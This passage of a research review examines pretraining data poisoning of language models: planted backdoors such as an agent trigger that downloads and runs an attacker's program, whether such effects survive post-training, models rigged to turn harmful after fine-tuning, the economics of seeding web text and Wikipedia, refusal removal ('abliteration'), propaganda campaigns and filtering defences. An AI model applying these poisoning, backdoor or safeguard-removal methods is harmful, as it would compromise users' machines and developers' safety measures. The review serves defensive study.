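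The figure of 250 is for one very simple behaviour, producing gibberish, in base models that Souly and colleagues did not put through post-training. More complicated behaviours seem to need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter agent. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but across 161 runs the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750.

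### An agent with a planted command

The most worrying follow-up study involves agents that can run commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents with clean supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The trigger was either a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, or a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's own request.

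When 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 92.7 per cent of requests containing such a path and 10.5 per cent of those containing the rare string. The success rate rose with model size; for file paths, it was 13.1 per cent in the smallest model and 51.9 per cent in the middle one. Clean models never issued the command.

These rates count a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

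1 − (1 − p)³².

This reaches 92.7 per cent when p is only about 8 per cent. The average rate per attempt could be higher, because some requests trigger the command more readily than others, but it can't be lower. An agent that handles thousands of requests would still run the command often enough to matter.

Later training hardly affected the file-path backdoor. Its success rate was 92.0 per cent after supervised training, 91.3 after DPO and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. The rate was low before post-training because the base model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so post-training on clean data made the backdoor usable.

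Documents that stated the rule as a fact worked much better than sample conversations that showed the agent following it. The conversations achieved only 3.2 per cent with the same trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a learned response pattern but don't correct a false belief.

In a single run with the rare string, the attack succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time with 2,500 documents, compared with 20.0 per cent with 500,000. Even 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish.

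### Beliefs after instruction training

The evidence that planted beliefs last is less consistent. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted preferences between rival companies in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When the planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the training text, it shifted the base models' preferences by about 19 points at every size. The table gives the shift towards the planted company, in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

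| Parameters | Base model | After instruction training | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The instruction data covered safety and general conversation and was not designed to correct views about aircraft or vaccines, yet it removed most of the effect in the larger models. This is hard to reconcile with the lasting beliefs that Zhang and colleagues found, and with the idea that post-training leaves beliefs alone. Among other differences between the two studies, Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of companies and used much smaller models than Zhang and colleagues did.

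Part of the fall may also come from a change of format. The base models answered questions laid out like the planted text, while the instruction-trained models answered them in a chat format they had never seen in pretraining. The belief might still be there but harder to elicit in that format. Testing the instruction-trained models in the original format too would have helped to show how much of the fall came from the change.

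Getting a model to replace a fact it has learned with a false one seems to take heavy repetition. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on a small corpus about 52 well-established facts. When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. The rate was 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and above 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. True statements on the same subject therefore limited the effect of false ones, and a well-known fact has many more true statements supporting it on the open web.

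Common, concrete facts shifted more than obscure ones in this experiment, though one might expect the opposite. The corpus contained only the chosen facts, so it is closer to a bad batch of midtraining data than to a few planted pages in a web crawl. Scores on an alignment benchmark stayed largely intact while the beliefs changed, which suggests that benchmark performance and factual beliefs are fairly separate.

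### Backdoors under further clean training

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming pretraining from a saved checkpoint. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. If planted backdoors generally faded as training went on, a model that many people had fine-tuned would be safer from them.

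Training directly against the planted behaviour quickly removed it. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues taught the model to answer German questions in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor after 2,000 examples, none of which needed to contain the trigger. Real safety training also works directly against a planted jailbreak, because it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It doesn't normally target gibberish, prompt leaking or a preference for one brand of printer. This may be why the jailbreak was the only one of the four original attacks that failed, although the weakness of the models is another possible reason.

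In experiments, later training disabled some backdoors planted by fine-tuning but not others. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training on harmlessness data deactivated a trigger for harmful compliance. Souly and colleagues taught Llama a similar triggered compliance, which also fell to near zero, but only after training on about 100,000 harmless examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a trigger for leaking the system prompt still worked about 40 per cent of the time after the model had been trained to classify news articles. The agent backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* (2025) survived extensive clean fine-tuning, but a quarter to a half of the original training data had been poisoned, which is far more than someone seeding data could expect to achieve.

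### Cured backdoors that return

A model may retain part of a backdoor even after it stops responding to the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers that had learned to misclassify any picture containing a trigger. They applied several published defenses, which reduced the backdoor's success rate to a low level. They then retrained the defended models for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the wrong label.

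The backdoors' average success rate quickly recovered to about 82 per cent in models treated with one of the best cures and 85 per cent in those treated with another. Clean models given the same retraining did not learn the backdoor, so the cured models must have kept some trace of it. Huang and colleagues found similar traces in language models, which relearned an earlier behaviour faster after training had reversed it.

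One lasting cure was to train the model on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger, but a defender would have to know the trigger to do this.

Min and colleagues needed triggered examples to restore the backdoor. Someone who removes a language model's refusals usually doesn't know that a trigger exists, and their training data won't contain it. The experiment makes it plausible that a planted jailbreak leaves traces after safety training, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary removal of refusals would restore the jailbreak. The experiment also used image classifiers, which differ greatly from language models trained on web text.

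### Models that change when a user fine-tunes them

The closest match to what a seeder would want is a model that looks harmless until someone else fine-tunes it. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that such models are possible. Before sharing a finished model, the attacker runs a program that repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the bad behaviour appears afterwards. The program also keeps the model's outputs before fine-tuning close to those of a harmless version.

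In one test, the attacker wanted the model to mention a fast-food brand. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, did so in 0.3 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning on mathematics and in 65.3 per cent afterwards. In another, a compromised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 3.1 per cent of harmful requests before the same kind of fine-tuning and to 94.7 per cent afterwards. An uncompromised copy reached 24.2 per cent, so most of the increase came from the attack rather than the usual damage of benign fine-tuning. A third behaviour, refusing harmless questions, reached at most 25.2 per cent.

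The attack appears fairly sensitive to the user's choices in Gloaguen and colleagues' results, although they describe it as robust to them. The brand rarely appeared after general instruction training on a version of Alpaca, which works directly against inserting advertisements. When users trained a compromised Llama-3.2-1B on medical questions, the brand appeared in 43.6 per cent of answers with full fine-tuning but only 8.8 per cent with LoRA. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, cut the figure to 0.6 per cent. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters.

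*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) demonstrated a similar attack on vision encoders, the networks that convert images into numbers for other models to use. Both attacks require control of the weights, so they endanger people who download altered models from strangers. A seeder, however, can only supply text and can't tune a model to respond to a future user's training. No experiment has produced this effect with planted web text.

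### Which plants came from pretraining

Only the first group in the table tests what a seeder could do. "Resumed pretraining" means the researchers trained an existing model further on the text instead of training one from scratch.

| Study | Planted behaviour | How the researchers planted it | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted in pretraining** | | | |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, prompt leaking, beliefs, jailbreak | Text, from scratch | All lasted except the jailbreak |
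| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command in an agent | Text, from scratch | Lasted, more strongly in larger models |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference between companies | Text, from scratch | Mostly gone in the larger models |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch from English to German | Text, resumed pretraining | Near zero after training against it |
| **Only resembles pretraining** | | | |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful compliance on a trigger | Fine-tuning | Near zero after 100,000 clean examples |
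| *MetaBackdoor* | Leaking the system prompt | Fine-tuning | About 40% success |
| *Malice in Agentland* | Harmful agent actions | Fine-tuning | Lasted |
| Min and colleagues | Misclassified images | Poisoned image data | Returned after retraining with the trigger |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Advertising, lost safeguards, needless refusals | Direct changes to the weights | Appeared only after fine-tuning |

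### What removing refusals would add

A planted jailbreak is useful to an attacker only if the model would otherwise refuse. A model whose safety training has been removed gives harmful answers with or without the trigger. Similarly, Souly and colleagues could not measure a planted jailbreak during pretraining, because a base model continues harmful text with more harmful text even without the trigger.

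R, the measure of how much of a planted effect removal reveals, can be negative here. Suppose that, when the trigger is present, a seeded model complies with 60 per cent of harmful requests and an unseeded one with 3 per cent. If both comply with 95 per cent once their refusals are removed, the gap between them falls from 57 points to 0, so R is 0 − 57 = −57 points. If refusals were that easy to remove, the planted jailbreak would be useful only in copies that still had most of them, such as a company's chatbot.

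Safety training doesn't try to correct false beliefs about printers or rivers, so any that survive post-training are already visible in the released model, and removing refusals need not strengthen them. The same is true of gibberish, prompt leaking and the planted agent command. Fine-tuning can make a model generally less accurate, as Halloran found with jailbreak-tuning, but that should affect seeded and unseeded models alike.

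There are two possible exceptions. First, if the planted claim concerns a subject that the model refuses to discuss, such as how to make a particular poison, removing refusals would expose the claim. Second, instruction training cut the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' largest model from 19.0 to 2.6 points, so a full return to the base model might bring back about 16 points. The usual ways of removing refusals probably wouldn't bring back much of this, because they leave most of the assistant's training in place, but a more thorough conversion, such as the one Morris tried with gpt-oss-20b, might.

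Nobody has yet tested either exception by removing refusals from a model with a belief planted in pretraining. The experiment would not be expensive, because Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints covering seven poisoning set-ups, five model sizes and three stages of training. Someone could erase the refusal direction in a post-trained model with planted beliefs, do the same to a model with the gibberish trigger as a control, and ask both models about Texas and California.

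## When seeding is worth an attacker's effort

Planting text may not be worth an attacker's time, even if its effect survives in the finished model. That depends partly on how many people use models without safety training and partly on what the attacker could do instead.

### What removal adds

No published study puts a value on cheap removal for a seeder. The formula below is original and deliberately simple. Count the planted effect at the end of pretraining as 1, and let

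- m be the share of all use that takes place on modified models
- r be the share of the planted effect that remains in intact models
- r′ be the share that remains in modified models.

Averaged over all use, the effect is

(1 − m) r + m r′ = r + m(r′ − r).

If nobody could remove safety training, m would be zero and the average effect would be r. Easy removal therefore adds m(r′ − r) to the average effect, which helps the seeder only if r′ is greater than r. The difference r′ − r equals R, the earlier measure of what removal reveals, divided by the size of the effect at the end of pretraining.

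The numbers in these examples are invented, with m at 0.05 throughout.

| Example | r | r′ | Removal adds | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: a false claim on a subject that intact models refuse to discuss | 0 | 0.6 | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Zero: a false belief about which river is longer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 × 0 = 0 | 0.50 |
| Negative: a trigger that makes the model comply with harmful requests | 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 × (−0.6) = −0.03 | 0.57 |

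Removing safety training can't add more than m unless it makes the effect stronger than it was at the end of pretraining. A seeder who wants to influence the general public therefore gains little from this if few people use modified models.

But m should count only the people the seeder wants to reach, and for some targets it could be high. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. A security service that planted faulty bomb-making instructions on the web would be aiming at people like this, and m might be close to 1. This is the clearest case where removal would help a seeder, though nobody has tested it.

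### How many people use modified models

Nobody knows m for the public as a whole, because people run these models on their own computers, where developers can't observe them. Counts of files and downloads give a rough idea of m. Most of these counts come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site for words such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. A repository usually holds the files for one model, and the whole site had over 2 million models. The 8,608 repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the models found may never have had safety training to remove.

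Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher figure in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They identified 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. But they counted any model without proper safeguards, whether or not someone had removed its safeguards. Five of the ten most downloaded were base models, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, and those five had about 50 million downloads.

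Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one person may download the same file many times or use a single download every day. A hosting company can serve thousands of people from one download, but hosting seems to be rare for uncensored models. When Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a large service that sells access to hosted models, only one of its 529 models was uncensored.

The supply has grown quickly since then. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 originals a month until October 2025, and about 338 a month after the release of Heretic, a free program that finds and erases a model's refusal direction with a single command. These counts rely on GPT-5's classification of the repositories, which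 10a Labs did not check by hand.

Almost any popular open-weight model will therefore soon have a version without refusals. Hobbyists call erasing the refusal direction "abliteration". *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) covered ten models in its experiments and found that other people had already published versions without refusals for nine of them.

But more models don't necessarily mean more use. 10a Labs also counted new applications built on uncensored models, which rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before Heretic appeared and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a program that makes models easy to download and run. Of the 1,643 applications, 25 per cent were explicitly malicious and 37 per cent were general chatbots.

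On this evidence, 1 per cent is a reasonable guess for the share of public use that takes place on uncensored models, and 10 per cent would be surprising. The company preference that Graf and colleagues planted in their largest model, which instruction training cut from 19.0 to 2.6 percentage points, shows what these values would mean. The best possible result for the seeder is that every uncensored version recovers the full 19.0 points. With m at 1 per cent, the average effect would be

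2.6 + 0.01 × (19.0 − 2.6) = 2.76 points.

With m at 10 per cent, it would be 4.24. Removal matters much to the seeder only if m is near the top of the plausible range and the planted effect returns almost completely.

### What the text would cost

Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens of misaligned text, or 1 per cent of the corpus, in about 7.4 million documents. An outsider could produce that much text fairly cheaply. According to 10a Labs, Venice.ai, which sells access to uncensored models, charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of them. Services usually charge more for the text a model writes. At an assumed $1 per million, 5.5 billion tokens would cost $5,500.

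Getting developers to train on the seeded text is the hard part. The nearest real comparison is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes in very large volumes. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for pretraining, had collected about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025. To match the volume of text Tice and colleagues used, a seeder would need about 185 times as many pages, and all of them would have to pass the developer's filters. Reaching 1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take 100 billion tokens, about 18 times the volume Tice and colleagues used.

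An attacker could seed training data more easily by editing Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia by timing edits so that developers download them before anyone reverts them. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the corpus they examined, so they estimate that an attacker could alter at most about 0.27 per cent of the corpus this way. That is only about a quarter of the share Tice and colleagues used, and the attacker would have to change millions of words in public without provoking a response.

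Planting a single false belief takes far less text than instilling a broad disposition. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or about a million tokens each. If the amount of text matters more than its share of the corpus, as Souly and colleagues found when they trained models to produce gibberish, an attacker might plant one belief with about 1,350 pages of the length Tice and colleagues used. A small organisation could publish that many. But removing safety training would not necessarily strengthen such a belief, and the broad dispositions it might strengthen seem to need billions of tokens.

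Fine-tuning costs very little by comparison. Sokhansanj cites a 2024 experiment that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction in a model of the same size for less than $5. Casper and colleagues estimate that even if a model could withstand thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, exceeding that number might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

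Someone who fine-tunes a model can also test the result the same day and try again. To test text in advance, a seeder would have to pretrain a model on it. At an assumed price of $2 per H100 chip-hour, each of Tice and colleagues' runs cost about $40,000 and produced a model far smaller than the ones a seeder would want to influence.

### Delay, filtering and the choice of model

An attacker may have to wait a long time for seeding to work. The English-language Pravda site dates from 2023, but Common Crawl held only 37 of its articles in November 2024. After the crawl, a developer still has to train and release a model before anyone can remove its safety training. A false story about next month's election would be useless by then, but a general claim about a country's leaders might stay useful for years.

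Some developers look for this kind of text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the pretraining data, partly by using official lists of restricted websites. Such lists can miss text that has spread to other sites. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of a public training corpus for text that matched Chinese state-coordinated media. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Zhang and colleagues also expect planted beliefs to pass most filters, because the text looks like ordinary English.

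A seeder can't choose which models will learn from the text or which of those will become popular. In the first quarter of 2024, 1 per cent of new uncensored repositories used models from Chinese developers. By the second quarter of 2025, the share was 55 per cent, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen models. Someone who had planned a campaign around Meta's Llama at the start of 2024 would by then have missed about half of these new repositories, unless Alibaba and Meta happened to collect the same pages.

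All these obstacles reduce the planted effect in both intact and modified models. If a page has a one-in-ten chance of reaching the corpus, the average effect falls to a tenth, and so does any increase from removing safety training.

### Five attackers compared

| Attacker | Cost and delay | Control over the result | What cheap removal adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a model directly | A few hundred dollars at most, hours | Full | Makes seeding unnecessary |
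| Seeds text and relies on businesses that fine-tune | Thousands to millions of pages, a year or more | None | About zero in the one direct test |
| Seeds text and relies on uncensored versions | The same | None | At most the share of use on those versions |
| Seeds text and relies on fine-tuning services | The same | None, and the provider can intervene | Probably about zero |
| Publishes a compromised model | A few hundred dollars, plus the time to find users | Full, but only over that model and its copies | A reason for strangers to download it |

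An attacker who has the weights and wants a model for personal use has no reason to seed anything and can pick the best model available that day.

Counting businesses that fine-tune models for ordinary work could make m much larger. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that fine-tuned versions of other models receive 21 per cent of the downloads in its Hugging Face data, and versions with further pretraining receive another 16 per cent. These figures cover more than language models and probably include assistants that developers tuned from their own base models, so they overstate outside businesses' share. But they exclude models that companies tune and keep private.

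Even if m were 0.2, the seeder would gain only if ordinary fine-tuning brought the planted effect back. Tice and colleagues found no sign that it does. A difference of 0.02 between r′ and r would have been hard to detect, but with m at 0.2 it would add 0.004 to the average effect. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, so the difference could also be negative.

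Users of uncensored models are closer to what a seeder would want, but how much they help depends on how the model was made. Erasing the refusal direction leaves the rest of the assistant in place. WYSU reports that Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at a US government-backed centre, said some uncensored models respond to a request for a bomb with a "bubbly persona" and call it a great idea. His description fits a cheerful commercial assistant that no longer refuses, and doesn't suggest that an older character has returned.

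The makers of some other uncensored models take public collections of example conversations, delete every refusal, and train a base model on what remains. Lin and colleagues found 183 models made with datasets of this kind. The ones built on a base model never received the developer's own post-training, so that training could not have suppressed a planted disposition. This makes them a sensible place to look for seeded dispositions. Seeding is still unlikely to succeed, because OpenAI's model trained on misaligned documents showed no general tendency to misbehave, even without safety training.

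Customers of fine-tuning services give an attacker little extra reason to seed text, because the provider can intervene and OpenAI is closing its self-serve programme. DFRLab also considers smaller developers and those who publish open weights the most exposed to planted text, because they rely more on public crawls and are less likely to filter them rigorously. The large companies that sell fine-tuning of closed models are probably harder to reach with planted text.

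An attacker who publishes a compromised model gains the most from safety training being easy to remove. Thousands of people want models that don't refuse requests and download them from strangers, so an attacker can offer one that works as promised but also contains a backdoor. Other people then spread it. The account huihui-ai published 192 original uncensored models, and others made about 1,800 compressed copies of them. The most active copier, mradermacher, takes requests from the public. Compression seems to leave the removal of refusals intact, since the compressed models that Lin and colleagues tested complied with harmful prompts 68 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the originals.

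Copies also remain available after the original is gone. Hugging Face no longer hosts the account Triangle104, which had published 936 compressed models, but 10a Labs reports that copies of them are still in circulation. An unknown publisher would still struggle to find users, because five accounts received 61 per cent of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data. Once somebody notices the backdoor, investigators can also use the file as evidence, by comparing its weights with the original release and tracing it to an account.

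### Attempts to plant text

The best-known campaign is Pravda's. Its roughly 150 websites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports a finding by the monitoring company NewsGuard that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. By May 2025, it was publishing as many as 23,000 articles a day, according to an Institute for Strategic Dialogue figure reported by Pulse Z.

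Nobody has shown that Pravda's articles changed what a model learned in pretraining. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked for evidence by giving a base model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether the model produced the rest. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B because few base models of that size are public, but its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared.

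Tests of other campaigns had mixed results:

- Llama reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce anything from a news site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
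- A Chinese network called Glassbridge had built most of its sites so that the text loads only when a browser runs the page's code. Common Crawl doesn't run that code, so the pages it archived were empty. Llama did reproduce a press release for a Chinese state documentary that the network had helped to circulate in plain form.

A model that reproduces an article must have seen it, probably many times, but it can do so without making the article's claims when someone asks about the subject. An article can also influence a model that fails to reproduce it. DFRLab says Pravda's presence in Common Crawl will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The 40,000 pages are at most 0.002 per cent of one crawl of about 2 billion items, so a skew is plausible on obscure subjects and much less plausible on well-covered ones. DFRLab also cites the finding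 that 250 documents can compromise a model, but those documents trained the model to produce gibberish, which is far simpler to plant than an opinion.

The best evidence that large amounts of published text can shift a model comes from China, though perhaps nobody there was trying to influence models. Waight and colleagues compared CulturaX, a public training corpus, with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or promoted. About 3.1 million of the corpus's Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with those articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent.

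They then trained Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, on further Chinese text and gave it ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the training had made no difference. Random Chinese web text had a smaller effect in the same direction.

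The experiment is closer to midtraining than to planting pages on the web, because Llama 2 had learned little Chinese and was trained on the articles all at once, at the end. Audits of commercial models gave results consistent with the experiment's, though. Waight and colleagues report that in a blind comparison, nine annotators judged the Chinese answer to a political question more favourable than the English one 75.3 per cent of the time. Some of that gap could come from Chinese writing in general rather than state media. The researchers also found that, across 37 countries, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

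A government's share of the available text can be even larger in a small language. State media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state-media articles.

### Search results as a faster route

Many reports of chatbots repeating propaganda concern web search rather than training. A chatbot with web search retrieves pages while it writes an answer, so a new article can affect the answer without changing any weights. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticised that figure because NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions and had counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they labelled it as disinformation.

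In their own test of four chatbots, Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5 per cent of 416 answers supported the false claim and 8 per cent referred to a Pravda site. Nearly all the references came in answers to very specific questions that few reliable sources discuss. The researchers call such gaps data voids and consider them a better explanation than deliberate manipulation. However, the test used only 13 questions, all in English and asked on one day. The two explanations also overlap, since a propagandist can deliberately publish on topics that few reliable sources cover.

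Later results depend heavily on the subject and language. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on contested subjects with little mainstream coverage, and two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of answers. For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

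This route can be very quick. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article about tech reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Members of an online group devoted to poisoning AI got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). But a search company can block the website as soon as it notices the false text, whereas text that a model has already learned stays in every downloaded copy.

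### Reach against control

The strongest argument for seeding is that it can influence many models at once, including closed ones, without the attacker modifying any of them directly. It is also easy to deny. A state broadcaster publishes articles for people to read, and no one can prove that it also meant them for a training corpus. Because the articles exist anyway, influencing models may take almost no extra effort. Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found has so far been indirect and unintentional, but warn that governments could start to pursue it deliberately.

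The low cost of removing safety training hardly matters to this argument, because the broadcaster's audience is the general public, who mostly use intact models, and a favourable view of a government can survive post-training. Souly and colleagues quickly removed a planted behaviour by training directly against it, so DFRLab goes too far in saying that a full and expensive retrain is the only cure for harmful text a model has learned. But this only works if the developer knows which behaviour to train against.

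The strongest argument against seeding is that most attackers have a specific aim and a better way to achieve it. Someone who wants harmful instructions can already download an uncensored model. Someone who wants to change what chatbots say about this week's news can publish a web page for them to find, and someone who wants a backdoor on strangers' computers can share a compromised model. All of these attackers can check whether the method worked and try again if it didn't.

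Seeding suits an organisation that already publishes a great deal, can wait years for results and doesn't need to know which models it has affected. That describes a few governments and perhaps some large companies. Their useful targets are subjects where they can supply much of the available text, such as politics in a language with few speakers.

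## Defences built into the weights before release

Once people have downloaded a model, its only remaining protection is what training has built into the weights. Researchers have tried to provide this protection by removing dangerous text before pretraining, by adding safety material to the pretraining text, and by training a finished model to withstand later fine-tuning. Developers seldom publish evidence that these defences work. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before release.

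### Removing knowledge before pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make models that never learned the biology relevant to weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of either ordinary text or filtered versions of it.

The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on dangerous biology. About 92 per cent of pretraining documents passed at once because they contained fewer than two of the terms. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of the midtraining documents. In a test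 on labelled documents, the list flagged 98 per cent of the dangerous ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice exam that Dombrowski and colleagues used to estimate the safety gap. Guessing should give 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered ones 34 to 35. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer on its own, the unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the filtered ones were close to guessing. Even the unfiltered model had little of this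 knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65 per cent on the same 868 questions.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology by fine-tuning the models on the dangerous papers. They ran 10,000 steps with 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens in each, which allows at most

10,000 × 16 × 2,048 ≈ 328 million tokens.

The actual total was 305 million tokens, but that counts two passes through the same papers, so the models saw only about 150 million tokens of distinct text. The filtered models withstood this training better than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Circuit breaking held up better than filtering against prompts that included 16 example questions with answers, and against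 direct changes to the models' activations, though those changes defeated filtering only on the multiple-choice version of the exam.

O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences, but say that 10,000 steps is not very many. The attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The researchers expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. WMDP's datasets and exams cost over $200,000, though this included writing the questions and covered two other fields.

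Filtering did not stop the models from doing well on 1,000 new biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer to each one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. The effectiveness of filtering also depends on how developers carry it out. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and others in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

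O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong details, then mixing the results into midtraining. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and the models often scored higher on the exam, perhaps because the extra biology-like text helped them guess. The researchers suspect that rewriting each paper separately did not give the models any coherent false belief. This is discouraging for a security service that hopes to plant faulty weapons instructions on the web, because the researchers controlled the whole corpus and still couldn't get the models to learn the false version.

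### Why missing facts are harder to restore than refusals

A few examples can restore compliance on almost any subject, because the model still has the knowledge and only needs to begin its replies differently. Facts don't generalise in this way. If a procedure has 200 details that a model has never read, text about 20 of them teaches it little about the other 180, so the attacker has to find and supply them all.

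O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this advantage applies only to knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus. A propensity, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, doesn't depend on particular facts. To test this, they took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another project, one of which had been trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples, five times over. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning, and it was much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained several examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues warn that larger models may behave differently.

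A disposition to deceive developers is also a propensity. A model can learn what deception is from novels, court reports and history books, most of which would pass a filter for text about AI. Tice and colleagues trained a filtered model that made fewer misaligned choices than the unseeded one, but fine-tuning it on bad advice still made it misaligned, and filtering had not made the bad behaviour noticeably harder to teach.

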